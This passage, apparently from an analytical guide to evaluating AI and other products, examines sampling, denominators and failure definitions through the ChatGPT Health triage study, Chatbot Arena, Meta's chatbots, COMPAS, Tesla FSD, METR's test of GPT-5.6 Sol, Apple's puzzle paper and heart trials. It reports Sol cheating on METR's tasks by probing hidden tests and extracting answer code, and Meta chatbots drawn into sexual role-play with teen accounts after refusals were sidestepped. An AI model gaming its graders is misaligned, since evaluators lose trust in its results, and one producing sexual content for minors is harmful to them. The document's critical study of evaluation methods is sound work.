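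The same pattern is more extreme in the study's findings on suicide warnings. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts. The researchers tested this with seven scenarios in two versions each, which made 14 vignettes, and again ran each vignette in 16 variants. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables show that the banner never appeared in ten of the vignettes, appeared every time in two, and appeared in only some variants of the other two. The 224 responses therefore provide little more information than 14 would.

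The test cases are still enough to show that the banner was inconsistent. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms and in none when the prompt added normal lab results. But Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, went further in the press release and called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". As the supplementary tables classify the scenarios, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to patients who had identified a method, and in 25 of 128 (20%) to patients who hadn't. One scenario supplied all 16 in the first group, and another supplied 23 of the 25 in the second. This is essentially a comparison of two scenarios, so it can't establish that the alerts become less likely as risk rises.

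### The replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), of Macquarie University in Sydney, tested the objection about format in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tested other models through the developers' APIs.

The first version of their paper, from March 2026, supported OpenAI. The researchers tested five models on their own set of 17 scenarios, first with the original study's exam-style instructions and then as plain messages like those a patient might type. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. In a separate test on an asthma case, three of the models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of responses when they had to pick a letter, and in 100% when they could answer in their own words. The researchers concluded that the exam format was causing the failures.

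Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran a better test on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the original study's 60 vignettes and keeping the medical facts fixed. Across all the vignettes, plain messages with free-text answers scored about three percentage points *lower* than the original format, reversing the earlier result. They wrote that their earlier claim that natural interaction rescues triage "is not supported in general form", and they narrowed the paper's title and conclusions. They attributed the reversal partly to the first test having used sparser cases, written with the help of language models, and having removed several instructions at once.

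The four emergency vignettes are the ones that bear on the headline figure. The table shows how many responses fell short of D.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, natural wording, free text | Six models, natural wording, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
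| DKA, with findings | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 to 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

(Two judge models scored the free-text answers and sometimes disagreed, hence the ranges.)

The six models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format, 50% when they answered a naturally worded message in free text, and 21% when they had to answer such a message with a letter. When the researchers kept the original wording and removed only the answer instructions, the rate was 35%. The rate clearly depends on the format, but the natural message with a free-text answer is the closest of these formats to what a patient would see, and it produced the highest rate.

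Part of that increase may come from the scoring. Every free-text answer that fell short of D counted as a C, but many of those answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency room if a home test came back high. Whether that advice is a failure is a question of severity, covered in a later section.

The 50% in free text is close to the original 52% only by coincidence, because the two totals come from different failures. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged the DKA patient described by symptoms alone, while the six models did so in at least half of their free-text answers.

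The first two columns also don't show that ChatGPT Health is three times worse than other models, because the replication used only one of each vignette's 16 variants, the one with no anchoring remark and no obstacle to care. On those same four prompts, ChatGPT Health fell short once, or 25% of the time, which is not far from the other models' 17%. The choice of variant can matter a great deal for some models. In an earlier check on the symptoms-only DKA vignette, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the emergency room in all eight variants without an anchoring remark but in only one of the eight with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16.

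The replication, like the original study, has too few cases. All eight failures behind its 17% figure come from a single vignette, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their main statistical tests don't account for related cases. Comparing formats on the same vignettes is sounder than estimating a rate from them, since an unusually hard case affects both formats. But four vignettes can't show how format would affect other emergencies.

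Results from other models also don't show whether the format raised or lowered ChatGPT Health's score. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested the 60 vignettes on three smaller models with public weights. With natural wording, free text scored 16.7 points higher than multiple choice in one model and 10.0 and 6.7 points lower in the other two.

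### Which parts of OpenAI's objection survived

OpenAI was right that the 52% doesn't describe real-world performance. The figure comes from one message per patient, one answer format and two medical conditions, and the replication found that changing the format alone could triple the rate in other models.

Nobody has tested whether ChatGPT Health does better in ordinary conversations. Some evidence fits OpenAI's account of how such conversations go. When the six models in the replication could answer freely, 60% of their answers gave advice that depended on missing information, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. But neither research team let the patient reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue, also plausibly, that real conversations would probably go no better, citing research in which real users left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice.

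The objection doesn't affect the claim that ChatGPT Health can under-triage an emergency. In five of 16 responses, it told a patient whose lab results showed DKA to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. These five responses are stronger evidence than the 28 asthma responses, because a clinician who reviewed part of the replication didn't accept that D was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient.

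Later results can't settle the matter, since they come from other products and other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses about respiratory problems from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. The 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the problem. A retest of the January product may no longer be possible, because OpenAI has since announced a successor, Health in ChatGPT, the subject of CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*

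### Publishing the best of several results

A sample can also become unrepresentative after testing, when someone chooses which results to publish. This was the complaint in a 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The operator, also called Arena, converts the votes into scores using a statistical method called Bradley–Terry. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, and one with an 11-point lead just under 52%.

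*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) objected that a handful of developers were privately testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best one. This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the variant's true score plus some luck, for example in which visitors happened to vote, and the variant that comes first has probably had more luck than the others. If the luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of two equal variants will score on average 0.56σ above its true level, the best of 20 will score 1.87σ above it, and the best of 50 will score 2.25σ above it.

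The two sides disagreed about the size of the effect. The critics' simulation showed a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants. Arena said the critics had claimed 100 points or more, and replied that the true figure was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena also said the critics had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily.

The multipliers above show why the estimates are so far apart. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a σ of about 27, while a gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies about 5. The gain is misleading only to the extent that this spread comes from luck. If some variants really are better, a developer that picks the winner gets a better model, as Arena argued when it said that its testing helps developers find their best models.

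Arena's reply allows a rough check, because it reports that the same model, submitted twice, scored 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of about 27 and 20 points. If those are 95% margins, σ was between 10 and 14, and the best of 20 identical models would gain roughly 19 to 26 points from luck. That is more than Arena's estimate of 11, probably because these scores came from fewer than 3,000 votes, but far less than the critics' 100, which would require much noisier scores. Arena's estimate looks about right for a model with thousands of votes and too low for one with few.

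Fresh votes reduce the problem because the winning variant's earlier luck doesn't carry over to them. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. But if the model already had 2,000 votes and Arena pools them with the new ones, about half of the original boost will remain. Scoring the chosen variant on the new votes alone would remove the boost.

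An evaluator makes the same mistake in the other direction if it tries 20 batches of questions and publishes the one with the highest failure rate. It should measure the rate on new cases instead.

### Drawing a better sample

To avoid these problems, an evaluator should first write down the population of uses that the result is meant to describe. "Medical emergencies" is too vague. "Conversations with ChatGPT Health in which a US adult describes a condition that needs emergency care that day" is specific enough for a developer to say whether a case belongs. Because this population consists of conversations, the evaluator should also let the model ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model that asks for the same information gets the same answer.

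The evaluator should then draw cases from that population instead of composing them from memory. The best source would be real conversations that users have agreed to share. The evaluator could also take a random sample of emergency-room records and rewrite each to include only what the patient knew before leaving home. This sample would miss people who never went to hospital, perhaps because a chatbot told them not to.

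The sample doesn't have to match the population's proportions. An evaluator can deliberately include many rare, dangerous cases if it weights the results by how common each kind is. The developer may be the only one who knows those proportions, so the evaluator should ask for them before the test. A developer that refuses to share even a rough breakdown is in a weak position to complain later that the cases weren't typical. If nobody can supply a breakdown, the evaluator can present the work as a stress test and report which cases failed without giving an overall rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted the term "stress test" at a reviewer's request but kept the 52% in their abstract.

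When planning the size of the test, the evaluator should count cases and not responses. Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten points takes about 96 independent cases (1.96² × 0.25/0.1² ≈ 96). Several responses per case reduce the number of cases needed, but the savings soon shrink. With ρ at 0.5, the trade-off looks like this:

| Responses per case | Cases needed | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
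| 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 72 | 144 |
| 4 | 60 | 240 |
| 16 | 51 | 816 |

Collecting two or four responses per case may be worthwhile when physicians have to write each case and responses are easy to generate. Going from four to 16 saves nine cases but more than triples the total number of responses.

The report should give the result for each case next to the overall rate, with an interval that accounts for clustering. Ramaswamy and colleagues published the counts for each emergency vignette, though only in the supplement. Outsiders need those counts to check the overall rate, for example by leaving out each condition in turn. Without the asthma patient, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate falls from 52% to 16%, and without the DKA patient it rises to 88%. When a single condition makes that much difference, the evaluator should lead with the results for each condition rather than the average.

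## Is the failure rate divided by the right number?

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) described hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots, some from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The chatbots often balked at first, but the testers could regularly get them into sexual role-play, even after giving an age under 18. In April 2025 a Meta spokesman called this use of the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". According to Dataconomy (2025), Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that users under 18 received over 30 days through Meta AI, its main assistant, and AI Studio, its service for user-made chatbots.

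The Journal had claimed that the behaviour occurred, and Meta answered with a figure for how often it occurred, which couldn't refute the claim however small the figure was. Nusca noted in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (2025) that Meta didn't deny the behaviour. A rate above zero among real teenagers suggests that the problem wasn't hypothetical, though "sexual content" may include milder material than the Journal's examples.

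### What 0.02% of responses means

A rate of 0.02% is one response in 5,000, but the rate per user is higher. If each response has an independent 0.02% chance of being sexual, a teenager who receives 100 responses has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰) of receiving at least one sexual response. For a teenager who receives 1,000 responses, the chance is about 18%.

Sexual responses probably aren't independent, because a sexual role-play produces one after another. If 10,000 teenagers receive 100 responses each, 200 of those million responses are sexual at Meta's rate. Spread randomly, they reach about 198 teenagers. If they come in role-plays of 20 responses, each with a different teenager, they reach only ten. So 2% is close to the maximum share of teenagers who receive a sexual response. The true share could be much lower, with a much worse experience for the few teenagers involved.

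Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 users had tried to start a sexual role-play, and only the ten succeeded. The failure rate is then 0.02% of responses, 0.1% of users, or 20% of users who tried. Someone who wants to know whether Meta's safeguards work needs the 20% figure, which can't be calculated from the 0.02% alone.

Only Meta could calculate its figure, since it holds the conversation logs and the ages on users' accounts. Outsiders also can't check how accurately it detected sexual content, which matters a great deal when the rate is this low. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would produce half of the 0.02%. If the detector missed half of the sexual responses, the true rate would be twice the measured one. If Meta went by registered age, its figure also leaves out children who signed up as adults.

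Meta still stopped accounts registered to minors from getting sexual role-play through Meta AI, and sharply curbed explicit audio in celebrities' voices. These changes don't show that the 0.02% figure was wrong, because a fault this serious is worth fixing even if it is rare. The spokesman said the changes would hinder people who "want to spend hours manipulating our products". But the Journal's testers often got past a refusal just by asking the chatbot to return to the earlier scene, and a Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts".

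NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, cited the company's internal tests, in which its chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time. Meta says it never released the product tested, and the testers presumably chose prompts likely to cause violations, so the 67% and the 0.02% could both be correct.

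### The COMPAS dispute

Unlike Meta and the Journal, the two sides in a 2016 dispute used the same records and still disagreed about whether a product was biased. The product was COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black people.

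Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, argued that the denominator should have been the defendants COMPAS had rated as higher risk. Among them, it said, black and white defendants reoffended at similar rates. In ProPublica's own tables, those rates were 63% and 59%.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, whose later work on comparing failure rates came up in the first section, showed why the two measures diverge. For any score that sorts people into "flagged" and "not flagged",

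FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) reoffenders. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the FPR.

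For example, a score could have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 in two groups of 3,000 people each, where half of group A and 40% of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffend, and the score flags them | 975 | 780 |
| Don't reoffend, but the score flags them | 650 | 520 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags (1 − PPV) | 650/1,625 = 40% | 520/1,300 = 40% |
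| Wrong flags as a share of non-reoffenders (FPR) | 650/1,500 = 43% | 520/1,800 = 29% |

The last two rows have the same numerators but different denominators, so Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about their own measure. Northpointe divided the wrong flags by everyone the score flagged and found no difference between the groups, while ProPublica divided them by everyone who didn't reoffend and found a large difference.

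Recalibrating the score wouldn't have ended the argument, because when base rates differ, two groups can't have the same positive predictive value (PPV), false negative rate and false positive rate unless the score never flags anyone wrongly. To give group B the same 43% false positive rate as group A at the same PPV, the score would have to flag 97.5% of group B's reoffenders but still only 65% of group A's.

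Statistics alone can't settle which measure matters more. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how often high scores are right, while a defendant who won't reoffend has more reason to care about the risk of being wrongly flagged. The base rate is also open to dispute, because the records show arrests and charges rather than crimes, and police may arrest members of one group more readily. The same arithmetic applies to an AI filter that blocks harmful requests in two languages. If the filter has the same PPV and FNR in both languages, but harmful requests are more common in one, it will block a larger share of the harmless requests in that language.

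### Tesla's crashes per mile

Tesla publishes a favourable safety rate for its driving software, but outsiders object to the comparison behind it. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car using it was ten times safer. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had compared crashes that set off its cars' airbags with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, used airbag crashes on both sides, the advantage fell from about tenfold to about threefold.

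Tesla defends the tow-away data as the closest match in severity among the federal sources. This defence is weak because the same data identify the crashes in which airbags deployed.

Tesla's latest claim is that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to the newsletter Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026). The size of that advantage depends heavily on which human drivers FSD is compared with. In July 2026, Tesla's US figures were one major collision per 5.5 million miles with FSD and one per 2.2 million miles in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's estimate for US drivers overall as one per 660,000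 miles. On these figures, FSD travels 8.3 times as far between major collisions as the average US driver, but only 2.5 times as far as a person driving a Tesla.

Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argued that the second comparison, between Teslas, is the relevant one for deciding whether FSD is safer on than off. The average US vehicle is 12.8 years old and the average Tesla 4.1, so a comparison with the national fleet partly measures the benefit of owning a newer car. Comparing Teslas with Teslas also removes the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes. Koopman also pointed out that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them, a problem this comparison reduces because it affects both groups.

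The next adjustment is for road type. *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for approval in Europe, gives the raw numbers for North America from January to October 2025. A crash is "major" if an airbag or similar restraint deployed.

| Road type | FSD crashes | FSD miles (millions) | Manual crashes | Manual miles (millions) | FSD crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 2,430 | 11,409 | 45% lower |
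| Arterial | 29 | 201 | 1,153 | 2,511 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 | 6,275 | 8,258 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 49 | 82 | 2,810 | 2,812 | 40% lower |
| All roads | 382 | 1,912 | 12,668 | 24,990 | 61% lower |

FSD's overall advantage of 61% is larger than its advantage on three of the four road types because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles, and major crashes are rarest on highways in both groups. If we apply FSD's crash rate on each road type to manual drivers' mix of roads, the advantage shrinks to 48%.

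Drivers also choose when to turn FSD on, and they may well avoid it in heavy traffic or bad weather. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data don't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. The FSD group also includes only cars with the newer Hardware 4 computer, but Tesla's definition of the manual group doesn't mention that restriction. Tesla describes its results as "observational associations" and not causal estimates in the European application, but calls the improvement "clear and undeniable" on its public safety page.

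Another objection concerns the numerator. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA requires a report if it was active within 30 seconds. If Tesla counts the crashes between those cutoffs as manual, then by the counts above, roughly 340 of them would have to move to FSD, almost doubling its 382 crashes, before its road-adjusted advantage disappeared. That seems like a lot for an extra 25 seconds, but only Tesla can settle the question, by publishing the 30-second count.

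The claim that Teslas had fewer major crashes per mile with FSD on than off, on every type of road, describes Tesla's data fairly well. But it doesn't follow that FSD makes a given trip safer. Koopman thinks a comparison under the same conditions might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous.

Critics have to choose denominators too. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed 14 times in about 800,000 miles. This was four times the human rate if people have a minor collision every 229,000 miles, a figure from Tesla's safety report, and eight times if they crash every 500,000 miles, a figure Fortune attributed to NHTSA. If the NHTSA figure covers only crashes reported to the police, the second comparison is unfair to Tesla, because NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Adjusting for that would change the human rate to about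 one crash per 200,000 miles and reduce the multiple to 3.5.

Motorhead treats a recent fall in miles per collision as a sign that FSD is becoming less safe. But it also reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift would raise the overall rate by about 7% even if FSD's driving had not changed on any road. FSD may also have become less safe, but separate rates for each type of road would be better evidence.

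### How to choose and report a denominator

An evaluator should start from the decision that the result is supposed to inform. Different decisions call for different denominators, and sometimes for none.

| Decision | What to count | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Should a parent allow this chatbot? | Share of users that age who meet sexual content | Developer |
| Do the safeguards work? | Share of attempts that get past them | Evaluator, for its own attempts |
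| Should a regulator act? | Total number of children affected, and how badly | Developer |
| Should a driver turn on FSD? | Crashes per mile with it on and off, in similar cars and conditions | Developer, in part |

If the result compares two groups, the events and the conditions need to match. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is a better example than Tesla. According to Reuters, Waymo compares specific kinds of crash, such as those in which airbags deploy, with the same kinds among human drivers in the same cities, and adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods where its cars drive.

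The report should always include the raw counts, because a ratio can look precise even when it is based on very few events. IT之家 reports that in five EU countries FSD had covered 41.9 million km of highway without a major collision, and that Tesla called this 8.5 times safer than manual driving. Zero collisions can't produce that multiple without a further assumption. The usual rule of thumb for zero events is to divide three by the exposure, which here rules out only rates above about one collision per 14 million km. On other roads, FSD had six collisions in 23.8 million km, and Tesla called this 2.8 times safer. Even if we treat the manual rate as exact, six collisions are compatible with FSD being anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.6 times safer.

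Where the data allow, the evaluator should report rates per response, per user and per unit of exposure, such as an hour of use or a mile. Reporting several rates makes it harder for either side to pick the most convenient one, and it shows how concentrated the failures are. For example, 0.02% of responses to teenagers might be sexual. If 2% of the teenagers have seen such a response, many have had brief sexual exchanges. If only 0.1% have, a few teenagers have had long exchanges, which probably calls for a different remedy.

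Often the evaluator can't calculate all of these. The Journal couldn't know how many teenagers had sexual conversations with Meta's chatbots, but it could have published how many of its own test conversations turned sexual and how many messages that took. Those numbers would have shown how the safeguards performed under a known kind of pressure, and another tester could have repeated the test after Meta changed the product.

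For the rest, the evaluator should name the missing data and who holds them (a later section covers how to get access). Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that the agency requires companies to report crashes but not the number of vehicles they operate or the miles those vehicles drive, so the public has the numerator of a crash rate without the denominator. In Meta's case, the missing data were the number of responses and users behind the 0.02%, the dates, the definition of sexual content and the detector's error rates. If an evaluator lists such items when it publishes and the developer replies with only a percentage, readers can see which items are still missing.

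## Who decides what counts as a failure and how serious it is?

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three ways of scoring these attempts.

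| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

The standard method measures how long a task Sol can complete within the rules. Counting cheating as success measures how long a task it can get past the grader by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that Sol would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, that assumption overstates its ability. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval stretches to 11,400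 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

A reader may want to know how long a task Sol could complete if cheating were impossible. Each disputed attempt would then have ended in an honest success or an honest failure, so the answer should lie between the estimates of 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, give or take sampling error. That range is too wide to be very useful. Even the lower end could be too high, because any cheating METR failed to detect counts as success under all three methods.

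METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on how one scores the cheating. However, it relies partly on OpenAI's own numbers, and it appeared in a post that OpenAI had to approve.

A developer could also dispute whether a behavior counts as cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, and it believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. If the instructions didn't prohibit reading a file, a developer could fairly call reading it resourceful. An evaluator can prevent this argument by listing the forbidden strategies in the task and publishing how many attempts it flagged on each task.

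### Apple's puzzles

A scoring rule can also record failures that no system could have avoided. In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four kinds of puzzle to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI that reason at length before answering. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell to nearly zero, which the researchers took as a sign of fundamental limits.

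The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came from Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, and not from any of the companies whose models had done badly. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of it. RCR Wireless attributed the paper to Anthropic in *Anthropic fires back* and later ran a correction. Lawsen then said the paper had been a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. Its objections still deserve checking, and some of them were right.

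The clearest objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple added pairs but kept the boat at three seats, which makes the puzzle impossible with more than five pairs. It then scored every attempt at these larger puzzles as a failure. The objection succeeded, and Apple dropped those puzzles from its revised paper, though its stated reason was that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably", not that they were impossible.

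The revised paper also points out that most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution, so the claim that these models were bad at River Crossing still holds. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) limited the test to solvable puzzles and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could get 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat. This is weak evidence against that claim because four seats make the puzzle easy. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings and hardly any planning. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where far fewer sequences work.

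Lawsen's objection about length limits was only partly right. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving a stack of n disks between pegs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Apple required the model to list them all. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not 13 (about 82,000). Apple has since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the full list takes only about 1,300 to 2,600 tokens.

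Lawsen's revised paper acknowledges this and argues that the models chose to stop early, quoting one model's statement that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Stopping early may explain some failures, but it can't explain illegal moves, and Apple reports that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length objection by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks. Their test also has a weakness, because each request started from the middle of the puzzle and the model may have had to work out its plan again, much as Sol did in the ARC-AGI-3 harness.

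Apple's scoring was also all or nothing, so one illegal move counted the same as complete nonsense. Under this scoring, a small, constant error rate would look like a collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles (0.99³¹), 8% of eight-disk puzzles (0.99²⁵⁵) and almost no ten-disk puzzles. But Apple's data suggest that the error rate also rose as the puzzles grew. A first error at around move 40 implies an error rate of roughly 2% per move, at which a model would solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them, so it apparently made fewer errors per move on the smaller puzzles. Readers can work this out only because Apple published the position of the first error as well as the success rate.

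The remaining disagreement was over what counts as solving the puzzle. Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, but he ran too few trials to measure it well. Apple replied that it wanted to test reasoning, not tool use, and that the models did no better when the prompt included the solution algorithm. Both results could be correct, since the models could write down the procedure but couldn't reliably carry it out by hand. This evidence doesn't support a claim as broad as "models can't solve the Tower of Hanoi."

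Lawsen noticed a smaller mismatch in a block-stacking puzzle, where the prompt asked for the shortest solution but the scorer accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have done worse than one that ignored them. Nobody in this exchange measured how large this effect was.

### How EXCEL defined a heart attack

Clinical trials have long handled severity judgments by defining each kind of event in the protocol and having a committee decide which patients' records meet the definition. Much can still depend on the definition, as the dispute over the EXCEL trial shows.

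The EXCEL trial compared stents, small tubes that hold a blocked artery open, with bypass surgery in 1,905 patients with a narrowed left main coronary artery. Abbott, which makes stents, sponsored the trial. The main outcome was death, stroke or heart attack. After five years, this had occurred in 22.0% of patients with stents and 19.2% of those who had surgery, according to Newswise's *New data show that patients with left main disease*. The difference of 2.8 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 6.5, and the investigators reported that it was not significant.

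The argument was about heart attacks around the time of the procedure. Both treatments can damage heart muscle, which releases an enzyme called CK-MB. As Ferrante, Guedeney and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mechanisms and Definitions of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction*, EXCEL counted a heart attack after either treatment if CK-MB rose above ten times the normal limit, or above five times with supporting evidence such as a changed electrocardiogram. The more common Universal Definition sets a lower threshold but always requires supporting evidence, and its criteria differ between stents and surgery. The investigators later published the rates under both definitions.

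| Definition of a procedural heart attack | After stents | After surgery |
|---|---|---|
| EXCEL protocol | 34 of 935 (3.6%) | 56 of 923 (6.1%) |
| Third Universal Definition | 37 (4.0%) | 20 (2.2%) |

Changing the definition barely affects the rate for stents but cuts the rate for surgery by almost two-thirds. Surgery can raise enzyme levels without a new blockage, possibly because surgeons stop the heart to operate. Cardiovascular News' *EXCEL analysis supports protocol definition of procedural myocardial infarction* reports that the result under the Universal Definition also depends on the blood test. Stents had the higher rate with CK-MB or a mixture of tests, but there was no significant difference with troponin, another marker of heart damage. The main result, the combined rate of death, stroke and heart attack, was similar for the two treatments under the protocol's definition but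 higher with stents under the Universal one.

The investigators had said they would publish heart attack figures under both the protocol's definition and the Universal Definition, but their 2016 paper gave only the first set. *Revascularization strategies in Non-ST segment elevation myocardial infarction* attributes the omission to a lack of troponin samples, which the protocol had made optional. In 2019 the BBC obtained unpublished data in which stent patients had 80% more heart attacks than surgery patients under the Universal Definition. The lead researchers called this "fake information", according to the BBC's *Surgeons withdraw support for heart disease advice*. Their own later figures for procedural heart attacks were 4.0% with stents and 2.2% with surgery, a ratio of about 1.8. Europe's association of heart surgeons withdrew its support for the treatment guideline that had drawn on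 the trial, while the European Society of Cardiology stood by it.

The investigators defended their definition by arguing that a heart attack should count only if it matters for survival, and should matter about equally after either treatment. In their analysis, heart attacks that met the protocol's definition roughly doubled the risk of cardiovascular death after both treatments. Heart attacks that met the Universal Definition predicted death after surgery but not after stents.

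This is a sensible criterion for a severity scale, but the evidence was thin. There were only 37 heart attacks after stents. Having one multiplied the risk of death by an estimated 1.14, with an interval from 0.35 to 3.67, which easily includes a doubling. Another trial, SYNTAX, had contrary results. Ferrante and colleagues report that, after surgery, enzyme rises alone didn't significantly predict death in that trial, but heart attacks with supporting evidence did.

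The claim of "no significant difference" therefore held under one defensible definition and failed under another, and readers of the 2016 paper had no way to know. Some treatments pass the same check. *Consistent Reduction in Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction With Cangrelor* reports that the drug's benefit held up under several definitions.

It also helps to report separately the outcome that requires the least judgment. In EXCEL, that was death from any cause. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* gives an odds ratio of 1.38 for stents compared with surgery at five years, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.85. The difference could still be partly due to chance, but nobody could attribute it to the definition of a heart attack. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be whether it deleted a user's files.

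### Rejudging the RECORD trial

In the RECORD trial, which tested the heart safety of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, the doubt was about whether the committee that judged the events had applied the definitions fairly. The drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, sponsored the trial and paid the committee's members or their institutions, as *Effect of the addition of rosiglitazone to metformin or sulfonylureas* discloses.

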